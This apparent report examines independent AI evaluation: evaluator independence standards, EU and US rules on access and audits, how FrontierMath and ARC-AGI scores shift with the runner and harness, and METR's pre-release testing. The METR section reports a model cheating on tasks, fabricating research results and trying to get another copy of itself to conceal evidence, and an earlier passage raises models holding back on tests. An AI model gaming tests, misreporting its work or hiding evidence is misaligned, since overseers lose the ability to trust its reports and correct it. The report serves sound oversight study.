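| Payment independent of results | Payment clause and funding statement | The amount, the payer and what triggers payment | That nobody made an informal promise of future work |
| Limits on other paid services | Declaration of other contracts, with their share of income | Whether the declared business is large | That the declaration covers affiliates and planned deals |
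| No financial interest among staff | Staff equity declaration | Which staff declared shares and whether they worked on the evaluation | That staff declared everything, including relatives' holdings |
| Cooling-off period | Employment clause and dates of previous jobs | Whether enough time passed between jobs | That nobody had already agreed to a later job |

The last column is never empty, but its entries vary in seriousness. Someone who signs a false equity declaration could lose their job, but an evaluator can soften a paragraph because it expects the developer to complain without anyone having signed anything.

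Redactions need particular care because some are legitimate. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that the developer see the report before publication and have a narrowly defined right to remove sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would also tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions.

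A redaction log could record the section affected, the type of information, the reason for removing it and whether the evaluator agreed. Suppose a developer removes the name of its monitoring software from one paragraph and the software's failure rate from another. Readers lose very little without the name, but they can't judge whether the monitoring works without the failure rate. They couldn't see that difference in a log that recorded only "two redactions".

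Developers also need a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to offer this in a structured way, without letting the company influence the conclusions. The evaluator could log the requested corrections in the same way, including any it rejected, because readers would want to know what those were about.

Evaluators should also record refused requests for access. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that they record each request for further information, with its rationale, timing and implications for the assessment. It would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Otherwise, a developer could benefit from withholding information, since an evaluator can't report a problem it had no means of finding. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would require the developer to grant any request for information unless it had a specific reason to refuse and gave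 that reason to the evaluator.

The same proposal for verification organisations has the evaluator write a plan before testing begins. The plan sets out the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. The report then separates the planned tests from any later exploration. The evaluator can still explore, but it can't run fifty tests, find one striking result and present that test as the one it had planned all along.

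### The EU Code and the state laws

Lawmakers use the word "independent" for several roles. The table compares the main texts with the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an expert body, licensed or otherwise recognised by a public authority, that checks AI systems against stated criteria.

| Text | Whom it covers | Who counts as suitable | What that person or body does | Timing |
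|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Companies that sign the Code | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" | Conducts model evaluations | Code dates from 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | A competent third party, financially independent of frontier companies | Audits compliance every year | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Organisations that want IVO status | Bodies that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods | Evaluates AI for those who choose to use it | Designation by 2028 |
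| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Registered auditors | Registers with the state | Registration by 2029 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | "An independent external auditor or evaluator" | Assesses safety practices | Signed in September 2026 |

Developers of general-purpose AI models can use the EU Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter sets a general duty to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The verb "conduct" makes this the closest of the texts to a rule about execution. A developer that ran every test itself and sent the results to an outsider would not seem to satisfy it.

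The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators should be, reported in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The AI Office has also endorsed key provisions of AEF-1, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The endorsement suggests that evaluators who follow those provisions are doing roughly what the regulator wants, but it does not make AEF-1 part of the law.

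Illinois has gone further by making outside audits compulsory. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that section 10(d) of SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check independently whether it complies with that section. *Key Institutional Considerations* adds that auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies.

These requirements leave the meaning of "financially independent" unclear. If the developer hires the auditor, it presumably pays the auditor too, so the phrase can't sensibly mean that the auditor receives no money from the developer. It might mean that the auditor owns no shares in frontier companies, or that it doesn't rely on one of them for most of its income. A firm that owns no such shares but has a single large audit client would meet only the first definition.

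The Illinois audit covers compliance rather than the model's behaviour. Under section 10(a)(5), a developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its precautions against them. An auditor could check much of this by reading records and interviewing staff, without querying the model. A press release about an "independent audit under Illinois law" therefore wouldn't show that anyone outside the company had tested the model.

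The audit can still be useful. A developer might promise outside testing in its framework and then skip it. An auditor who asks for the contracts and reports could discover this, which an evaluator with access to only one model can't easily do.

California's SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an evaluator as an IVO if the evaluator demonstrates "expertise, independence, and documented methods". According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, organisations that want to be IVOs must have the designation by 2028, but developers do not have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

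Designation, like the accreditation of a testing laboratory, applies to the organisation and doesn't show what happened in a particular evaluation. A designated IVO could run every test for one customer and read only documents for another. Registration is even weaker evidence, unless the state requires auditors to prove something to register.

Other American laws and bills tie more consequences to the evaluator's verdict. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot with up to five IVOs. Companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A favourable report might then help a company defend itself in court, giving it a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. A bill in Ohio would let the state revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO loses its independence or its methods become obsolete. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require large frontier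 developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.

The White House accord is a voluntary agreement, not a law. President Trump announced it in September 2026, and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

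The word "or" lets companies meet the promise in very different ways. An auditor could review a company's safety procedures from its files, or an evaluator could spend months testing its models. Still, because the promise is public, journalists and customers could ask each company for the outsider's name and contract terms, and for a list of the tests the outsider ran itself.

### Access levels for the EU Code

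The EU Code also requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. It allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or other more innovative processes, so a developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about whether the developer has done enough.

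They propose three access levels, each combining a depth of access to the model with an amount of information about it. They believe the levels match the Code's three meanings of "appropriate", but expect the standards to change over time.

At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access and minimal information. It can send questions to the model and read the answers, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Black-box access can also include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or the option to turn off safety filters. The information might include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a list of safety measures, and the topics left out of the training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues treat this as current best practice and suggest it for minor updates or models that pose little systemic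 risk.

AL2 adds grey-box access and substantial information. The evaluator can see part of what happens inside the model and can use its own data to train the model further. It may also see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. For the rare behaviour in the earlier example, an evaluator that knows which answer it is worried about can use these to calculate how likely that answer is, instead of asking thousands of times. The evaluator also learns more about the developer's own tests, including their methods and sample sizes. This level might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities.

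AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can inspect and change the model's internal states, choose the mathematical target for further training and test the safety filters separately from the model. It can also read the developer's full evaluation reports and transcripts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest this level when capabilities jump sharply or when a decision to release the model depends on the results.

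If the model solves 20 of the benchmark's 200 hacking tasks at AL1, the evaluator may not know whether the model lacks the skill or is holding back. At AL2, the evaluator can train the model briefly on hacking problems and run the tasks again. If it then solves 120, the first score badly understated what someone with the same access could get the model to do. At AL3, the evaluator can also look for signs inside the model that it recognised the test.

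Deeper access creates risks for developers. Log-probabilities can help someone work out details of the model's design, and knowing a filter's weaknesses could help an attacker. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, on-site work and interfaces that keep the model on the developer's servers. With such an interface, the evaluator must trust that it reports the model's internal states correctly.

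Time is a separate aspect of access. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, and a reader who knows the dates of access can compare them with that figure. Twenty days of black-box access don't replace a day of white-box access, because some problems are very hard to find from outside the model, nor does the single day replace the twenty, because deeper tests take longer to prepare.

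Treating the lowest level as "best practice" is somewhat odd. The label may accurately describe what the better developers do now, but it could also let a developer claim "appropriate" access while providing very little. Researchers proposed the mapping, and no regulator has to accept it.

The Commission wants deeper access for its own evaluations. The AI Act lets it request access through interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that commented on a draft EU rule, says access under the draft would include model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so an evaluator who had them could run tests without the developer's servers. The draft covers the Commission's powers and does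 not give private evaluators the same right.

These access levels are easy to confuse with the AI Assurance Levels mentioned earlier, which describe how much confidence an audit provides. The access levels also don't show who ran a test. An evaluator with AL1 access can run every test itself, while one with AL3 access might spend most of its time reading the developer's transcripts.

### Who wrote the standards

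*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists the Forum's founding members as Transluce, METR, RAND, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Several of them evaluate AI systems. Conrad Stosz, the first-named author of AEF-1, heads governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum. He also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Miles Brundage of AVERI and staff from METR. Some of the people who proposed the safeguards therefore work for organizations that would have to follow them.

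This is normal when a profession is new, since few other people know enough to write the rules. But it raises the suspicion that established evaluators will write conditions they can already meet, and that a government or a customer will then require new evaluators to meet them too.

Adan and colleagues provide the best evidence that many evaluators cannot meet the conditions. They object that AEF-1 presupposes an evaluator with enough access to be worth assessing, and they ask what would let an evaluator get that access. In the twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 that they studied, teams that controlled the design of a test but not the computers, funding or model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. Such a team could choose excellent questions in Kiswahili but lose its free credits before repeating the test on the next model.

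Bak-Coleman makes a different complaint in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the first of his two essays. He argues that the Forum, which now has twelve members, has close ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations and staff who move between organisations. One of his examples is Guidelight, whose chief executive was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. A reader would want to see a past job like this declared, although it doesn't show that someone's judgement is biased and may be how they learned what to look for.

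Shared opinions may also weaken evaluators' independence. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites research on the social ties between evaluators and frontier company staff, who often have similar ideas about which AI risks matter. This could create a "monoculture" in which evaluators overlook the same things as the developers. Disclosing shares and salaries would not reveal these shared views. The paper's authors include people from an evaluation company and an evaluation foundation, so they too have an interest in which organisations the rules favour.

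The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. The Center is a member of the Forum, and Bak-Coleman treats it as an exception to the funding pattern he criticises.

After Bak-Coleman's first essay, people involved in the project contacted him and cited AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously. He was not persuaded and replied in a second essay. The Forum's letter asks companies to embed several evaluation organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and to let them report where they disagree. This would reduce the danger of a monoculture if the organisations really differed.

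A defender could add that many of AEF-1's conditions are demands on the developer. A small university team fails the access condition because the developer won't give it access, not because it is small, and a written standard might help it ask. A rule against payment for good results is also no harder for a small evaluator to follow than for a large one.

This defence is stronger for some conditions than for others. A team that meets the condition on resources by accepting free computing credits from the developer may become more dependent on that developer. A common fund could help, such as the one Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes, which frontier companies would pay into. Developers can also choose whom to invite, so a standard that describes good access may mostly help the evaluators they already know.

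Some of the harm comes from treating the conditions as a single pass-or-fail test. A team with complete control over its methods but only 300 attempts would fail, even though its findings might be the only ones available for a particular language. If evaluators reported each condition separately, readers could trust the team's findings while giving less weight to what it did not find.

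## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: how scores change with the runner and the set-up

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, announced its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024, about a year before AEF-1 came out. It consists of hundreds of original problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours to solve, and leading models solved less than 2% of them. OpenAI had paid for the work, but the public and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this.

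The dispute that followed was about Epoch's independence, but FrontierMath is also informative about execution. OpenAI and Epoch each ran a model called o3 on it and got very different scores. ARC-AGI, a family of reasoning benchmarks, produced an even larger gap in September 2026, although a single organisation ran both tests.

### OpenAI's funding and access

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the fullest account of the agreement. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and asked for it before the November announcement. OpenAI agreed only later, before its 20 December 2024 presentation of o3, which included FrontierMath results. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support in an updated version of its paper, but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers.

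In January 2025 an Epoch contractor who writes as "Meemi" published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Meemi complained that Epoch had not told contributors about the funding, and believed most of them expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and acknowledged that OpenAI had "a large fraction of FrontierMath problems and solutions".

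Fortune also wrote that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch not to tell anyone. Epoch, however, said that the agreement stopped it from naming OpenAI in public, but that it could have told the contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI was to receive the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its account, so it could not have been a check on the December score. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. A developer can also gain from a benchmark without training on it, such as by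 using it to choose between versions of a model.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly. Its later reports are much more specific about data access. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions.

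Epoch also scored the two groups separately. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 held-out solutions in Tiers 1–3, a gap would have to be about 15 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The holdout could therefore reveal that a model had memorised most of the answers, but probably not that it had memorised a few. Epoch ran GPT-5.4 itself, but doing so doesn't protect against leaked answers.

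### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

In December 2024, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings" (quoted in BusinessGhana). Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. Epoch's lead mathematician said at the time that Epoch couldn't vouch for OpenAI's results until it had finished its own evaluation, according to AINews' *Epoch AI Faces Criticism Over OpenAI Funding Transparency for FrontierMath*. In that evaluation, which Epoch published on 18 April 2025, two days after OpenAI released o3, the model scored about 10%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports both figures.

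Chance does not explain the gap. The standard error is about 3 percentage points for a score of 25% on 180 problems, and about 2 points for a score of 10% on 290. But at least two things, and probably four, had changed since December besides who ran the test.

OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind ARC-AGI, that the o3 it released was a different model from the "o3-preview" that ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI presumably used the preview for FrontierMath too. ARC Prize tested both models on ARC-AGI-1, its first benchmark. The Decoder reported that the preview scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute, while the released model scored 41% with low compute and 53% with medium. "Low" may not have meant the same amount of compute for both models, but ARC Prize ran both tests, so the 35-point drop at low compute is good evidence that the version mattered.

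The computing budget probably differed as well, which can affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the o3 preview scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times the computing. Extra attempts might help more or less on a mathematics benchmark, so we can't assume the same 12-point gain there.

OpenAI may also have used a better harness, but outsiders can only guess. When Epoch found a similar gap earlier for a smaller model, o3-mini, it wrote that "we lack full insight into their methods" (quoted in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*).

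Finally, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set contains all 180, a model that got those 45 right and failed all 110 new problems would still have scored about 16%. The new problems could then explain more than half of the gap, but not all of it.

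According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI published both a higher and a lower score for o3 in December, and the lower one matched what Epoch later found. If OpenAI could get both results itself, the choice of settings can explain the gap without anyone having altered or discarded results. Leading with the higher score was still misleading, since many readers would have expected the model they could buy to reach it.

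Nobody can now fully separate the causes. Epoch could run the released o3 on the 180 old problems to isolate the effect of the problem set, but measuring the effect of the model version would require the preview, which OpenAI never released.

### Who ran GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4

By 2026 the best models were solving most of Tier 4, and the benchmark needed corrections. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 43 in Tier 4. Before the update, OpenAI and Epoch could have followed their procedures perfectly and still marked some correct answers wrong.

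OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% for the model on this corrected set. Two of the 43 problems are public, and the score matches 40 correct answers on the other 41. OpenAI writes that its GPT evaluations "were run in our research environment or via our API", the interface through which outside programs send questions to a model. This doesn't establish who ran the test, because an outside evaluator could also use the API. Epoch AI doesn't say who ran it on its benchmark page either.

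The arithmetic suggests that Epoch was involved. When Epoch tested GPT-5.4, it was withholding the questions and answers to 20 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. A single run can score 97.6% only if it includes all 41 problems left after the June update, and OpenAI could not have run them all alone if Epoch still withholds what remains of those 20. In that case, leaked answers would explain little of the score, because Astra must have solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen, even if all seven that Epoch removed from Tier 4 came from the withheld 20.

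That inference relies on a rounded percentage, though, and it doesn't hold if OpenAI has received more problems since. Until Epoch or OpenAI says who ran the test, readers should treat the score as developer-reported.

Developers and evaluators sometimes split the work. Epoch AI has used 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI, its developer, conducted. Epoch graded the answers, but its role was closer to a records review than to an evaluator-run test.

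Results on Epoch's newest mathematics benchmark depend less on who runs it. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. There are no answers to leak, and anyone with the proof can check it, whoever ran the model. Every model gets the same problems and a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Failures still depend on the set-up, because a model might solve more with a better harness or a budget of $3,000 per problem.

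### How ARC Prize verifies a score

ARC-AGI tasks are puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training but that have been hard for AI systems. Companies often announce their scores, so ARC Prize has a policy for separating scores it has checked from those it hasn't.

Anyone can practise on the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it sends through the developer's API. The developer must agree not to retain the data. ARC Prize accepts that some tasks may still leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. A third set is used for the organisation's public competition and is never sent to a commercial API. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this set "theoretically free from leakage".

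ARC Prize runs the tests of commercial models itself, so these are evaluator-run tests. It uses software it has published and states the model name, reasoning level and token limit (a cap on the amount of text) for each run. It doesn't average several runs. Models get no web search, partly because a search could leak the hidden tasks, and any other tool must appear in the published settings.

Independent researchers can also submit a system for verification. They have to package it so that ARC Prize can swap in the hidden tasks and start the run. ARC Prize then compares the hidden and public scores, which must be within 3 points of each other on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. A larger gap may mean that the system learned the public tasks.

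ARC Prize posts the results it has verified on an official leaderboard, and the system's maker may show a badge next to the score. ARC Prize keeps a separate community leaderboard for scores it has not verified, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes any result marked "preview" as unofficial. Readers can therefore tell from the badge that ARC Prize ran the test, but not which harness it used.

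ARC Prize also has conflicts of interest to manage. It accepted donations from five AI labs towards ARC-AGI-3, and says donors get no influence over testing and no special access to hidden tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a lab must withdraw from decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the policy as a whole, but not each result.

The policy also caps a run on the semi-private set at $10,000. ARC Prize applied an older version of this limit to o3-preview in 2024, when only the cheaper run qualified for the leaderboard. Yet each of its 12 published Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $17,000. This probably didn't favour OpenAI in any important way, but a verifier should explain any exception to its own rules next to the score.

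### Two scores from one executor

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people. In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see a list of recent moves and some brief notes, but not the rest of its earlier thinking.

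OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, so on its own the result was developer-reported evidence, and the company had an obvious interest in a higher score.

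ARC Prize then tested the idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the semi-private games, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the "Standard" harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness, which uses the developer's features for managing memory. These two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but at the highest level the gap is still 36 points (62.7% against 98.6%). With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best Standard score.

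ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which makes comparisons between companies fairer. ARC Prize also thinks that a truly general AI should manage without special features. The Provider Adapter score better reflects what customers can get from Astra, since they can turn these features on. OpenAI's complaint was therefore reasonable, and ARC Prize responded well by adding a second harness while keeping the first.

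The Provider Adapter gives the developer a larger part in the run. ARC Prize starts the test and can replay every move, but it can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves between requests. An evaluator can therefore run two tests itself and have quite different amounts of evidence from each.

OpenAI's launch table shows Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the 99.9% and 7.8% figures were widely compared without that explanation, including in TNW's own reporting. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

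The gap with Claude may be even weaker evidence about the models. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness. This is a vendor's unverified claim about its own product, but if it is roughly right, a good harness can take either company's model close to the maximum.

### Which gaps come from the executor

A gap between two scores can be attributed to who ran the test only if both parties tested the same model version on the same tasks, with the same harness and budget. None of the comparisons below meets these conditions.

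| Comparison | Scores | Executor | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | About 25% and 10% | OpenAI, then Epoch | Model version and problem set; probably budget and harness |
| o3-preview and released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, low compute | 76% and 41% | ARC Prize both times | Model version; possibly budget |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% and 38.3% | OpenAI both times | Harness |
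| GPT-6 Astra on semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games | 62.7% and 99.9% | ARC Prize both times | Harness and reasoning level |

The executor cannot explain the score differences in the last three rows, because it didn't change. It could in principle explain the difference in the first row, but OpenAI's own lower score means we don't need to assume a dishonest or careless run.

Some smaller differences come from the executor's decisions. When Epoch tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21 of the 290 problems failed to complete after at least ten retries, and Epoch marked them wrong. Another executor might have waited for a better connection. The model solved about 10% of problems, so completing the 21 would have added about two correct answers, or less than one percentage point. Readers can estimate this effect only because Epoch published the number of failures.

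Close agreement between two evaluators needs the same careful reading. OpenAI reports 57.9% for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work on a computer's command line. Suppose an outside evaluator ran the same test and got 60%. With 100 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the two results would be statistically indistinguishable. That would be good evidence that OpenAI had not greatly inflated its score, but a faulty task or a model that had seen the answers could still affect both results.

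A model can also get the same score in two set-ups by solving different sets of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, one through the ChatGPT website and one with Epoch's usual harness. The model solved six of 48 problems in each run, but only four of the solved problems were the same.

A developer sometimes reports a less favorable result for its own model than an independent tester does. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the two models were level on its index. A change in the index is a more plausible explanation than OpenAI understating its own model's performance. A reader who knew only who had published each figure might have attributed the difference to the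 publisher, so a record of a run needs to state the test version and harness as well as who ran the test.

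## Tests that METR ran on unreleased models

Epoch and ARC Prize can test most models once they go on sale, but an outsider can test an unreleased model only if the developer grants access. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models this way since 2023. It studies whether AI systems can carry out long tasks without human help, especially tasks that would speed up AI research. It ran its own tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Each developer decided what METR could see and reviewed its report before publication.

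METR started with much less access. When it tested GPT-4 in 2023, it worked with early versions, couldn't train the model further and never received the version that OpenAI released. METR later wrote that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because the tests were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

### What OpenAI gave METR

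METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API, together with a "railfree" version, presumably one with some safeguards removed (METR, 2026). METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire on risk. METR's summary doesn't give the dates of access, so readers can't compare its length with the EU Code's 20 business days.

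METR then ran its own set of software tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. OpenAI supplied other information, including scores on other benchmarks and accounts of incidents where the model had misbehaved inside the company. METR also had to trust that the version labelled final was the one OpenAI would release.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it writes that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

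An informal understanding is weaker than a contract clause because it depends on both sides respecting it when the findings are bad. METR's statement that nothing important changed is also hard for a reader to check. After an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, gave readers slightly more information by listing what the published version left out, including details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning and context about an interim report. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. A reader can at least see from his list that the missing material included evidence about the model's behaviour as well as company secrets.

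### Three time horizons for one model

METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon might finish or fail a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

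To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve of success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. This requires deciding what counts as a success, which was unusually difficult with Sol.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In some cases, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests for its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

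METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. At 2,000 working hours a year, the interval in the middle row runs from less than two days of human work to more than five years.

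An invented example shows how scoring alone can do this. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that take a person 4 hours and ten that take 16 hours. It solves six of the shorter tasks honestly, cheats on two and fails two. It solves two of the longer tasks honestly, cheats on six and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 60% on the shorter tasks and 20% on the longer ones, and the horizon is about 6 hours. If the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, the rates are 75% and 50%, so the horizon is 16 hours, although only four of the longer tasks remain. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% for both lengths, and the data don't show where it would fall to 50%.

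Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether Sol can do the work as instructed, but it probably understates what Sol could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with work it didn't do, though finding a hidden bug can take considerable skill.

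Even 11.3 hours may be too high under the usual rule, because if METR missed some of the cheating, it counted false successes. METR also believes that the wording of its tasks and its harness prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could have got a different result from the same version of Sol.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So although METR ran the test, its conclusion depended partly on results that OpenAI reported. METR was open about this, but a headline such as "METR finds Sol below the critical threshold" would leave that out.

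Running the tests was still worthwhile. Because METR held the raw outputs, it could find the cheating, score the same attempts in three ways and publish all three results. If OpenAI had run the tests and reported only one horizon, readers would probably not have known that the others existed. OpenAI, which had little reason to invent the cheating, also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, according to R&D World.

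METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. That argument is reasonable for misbehaviour that a model hides poorly, but weaker if the model is skilled at hiding it, and some of the incidents OpenAI reported involved attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR writes that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think a test before release can settle this, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

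In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described the abilities most relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure", this time in public models.

### Ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5

METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days, half the EU Code's figure. It used five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another task tested conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments.

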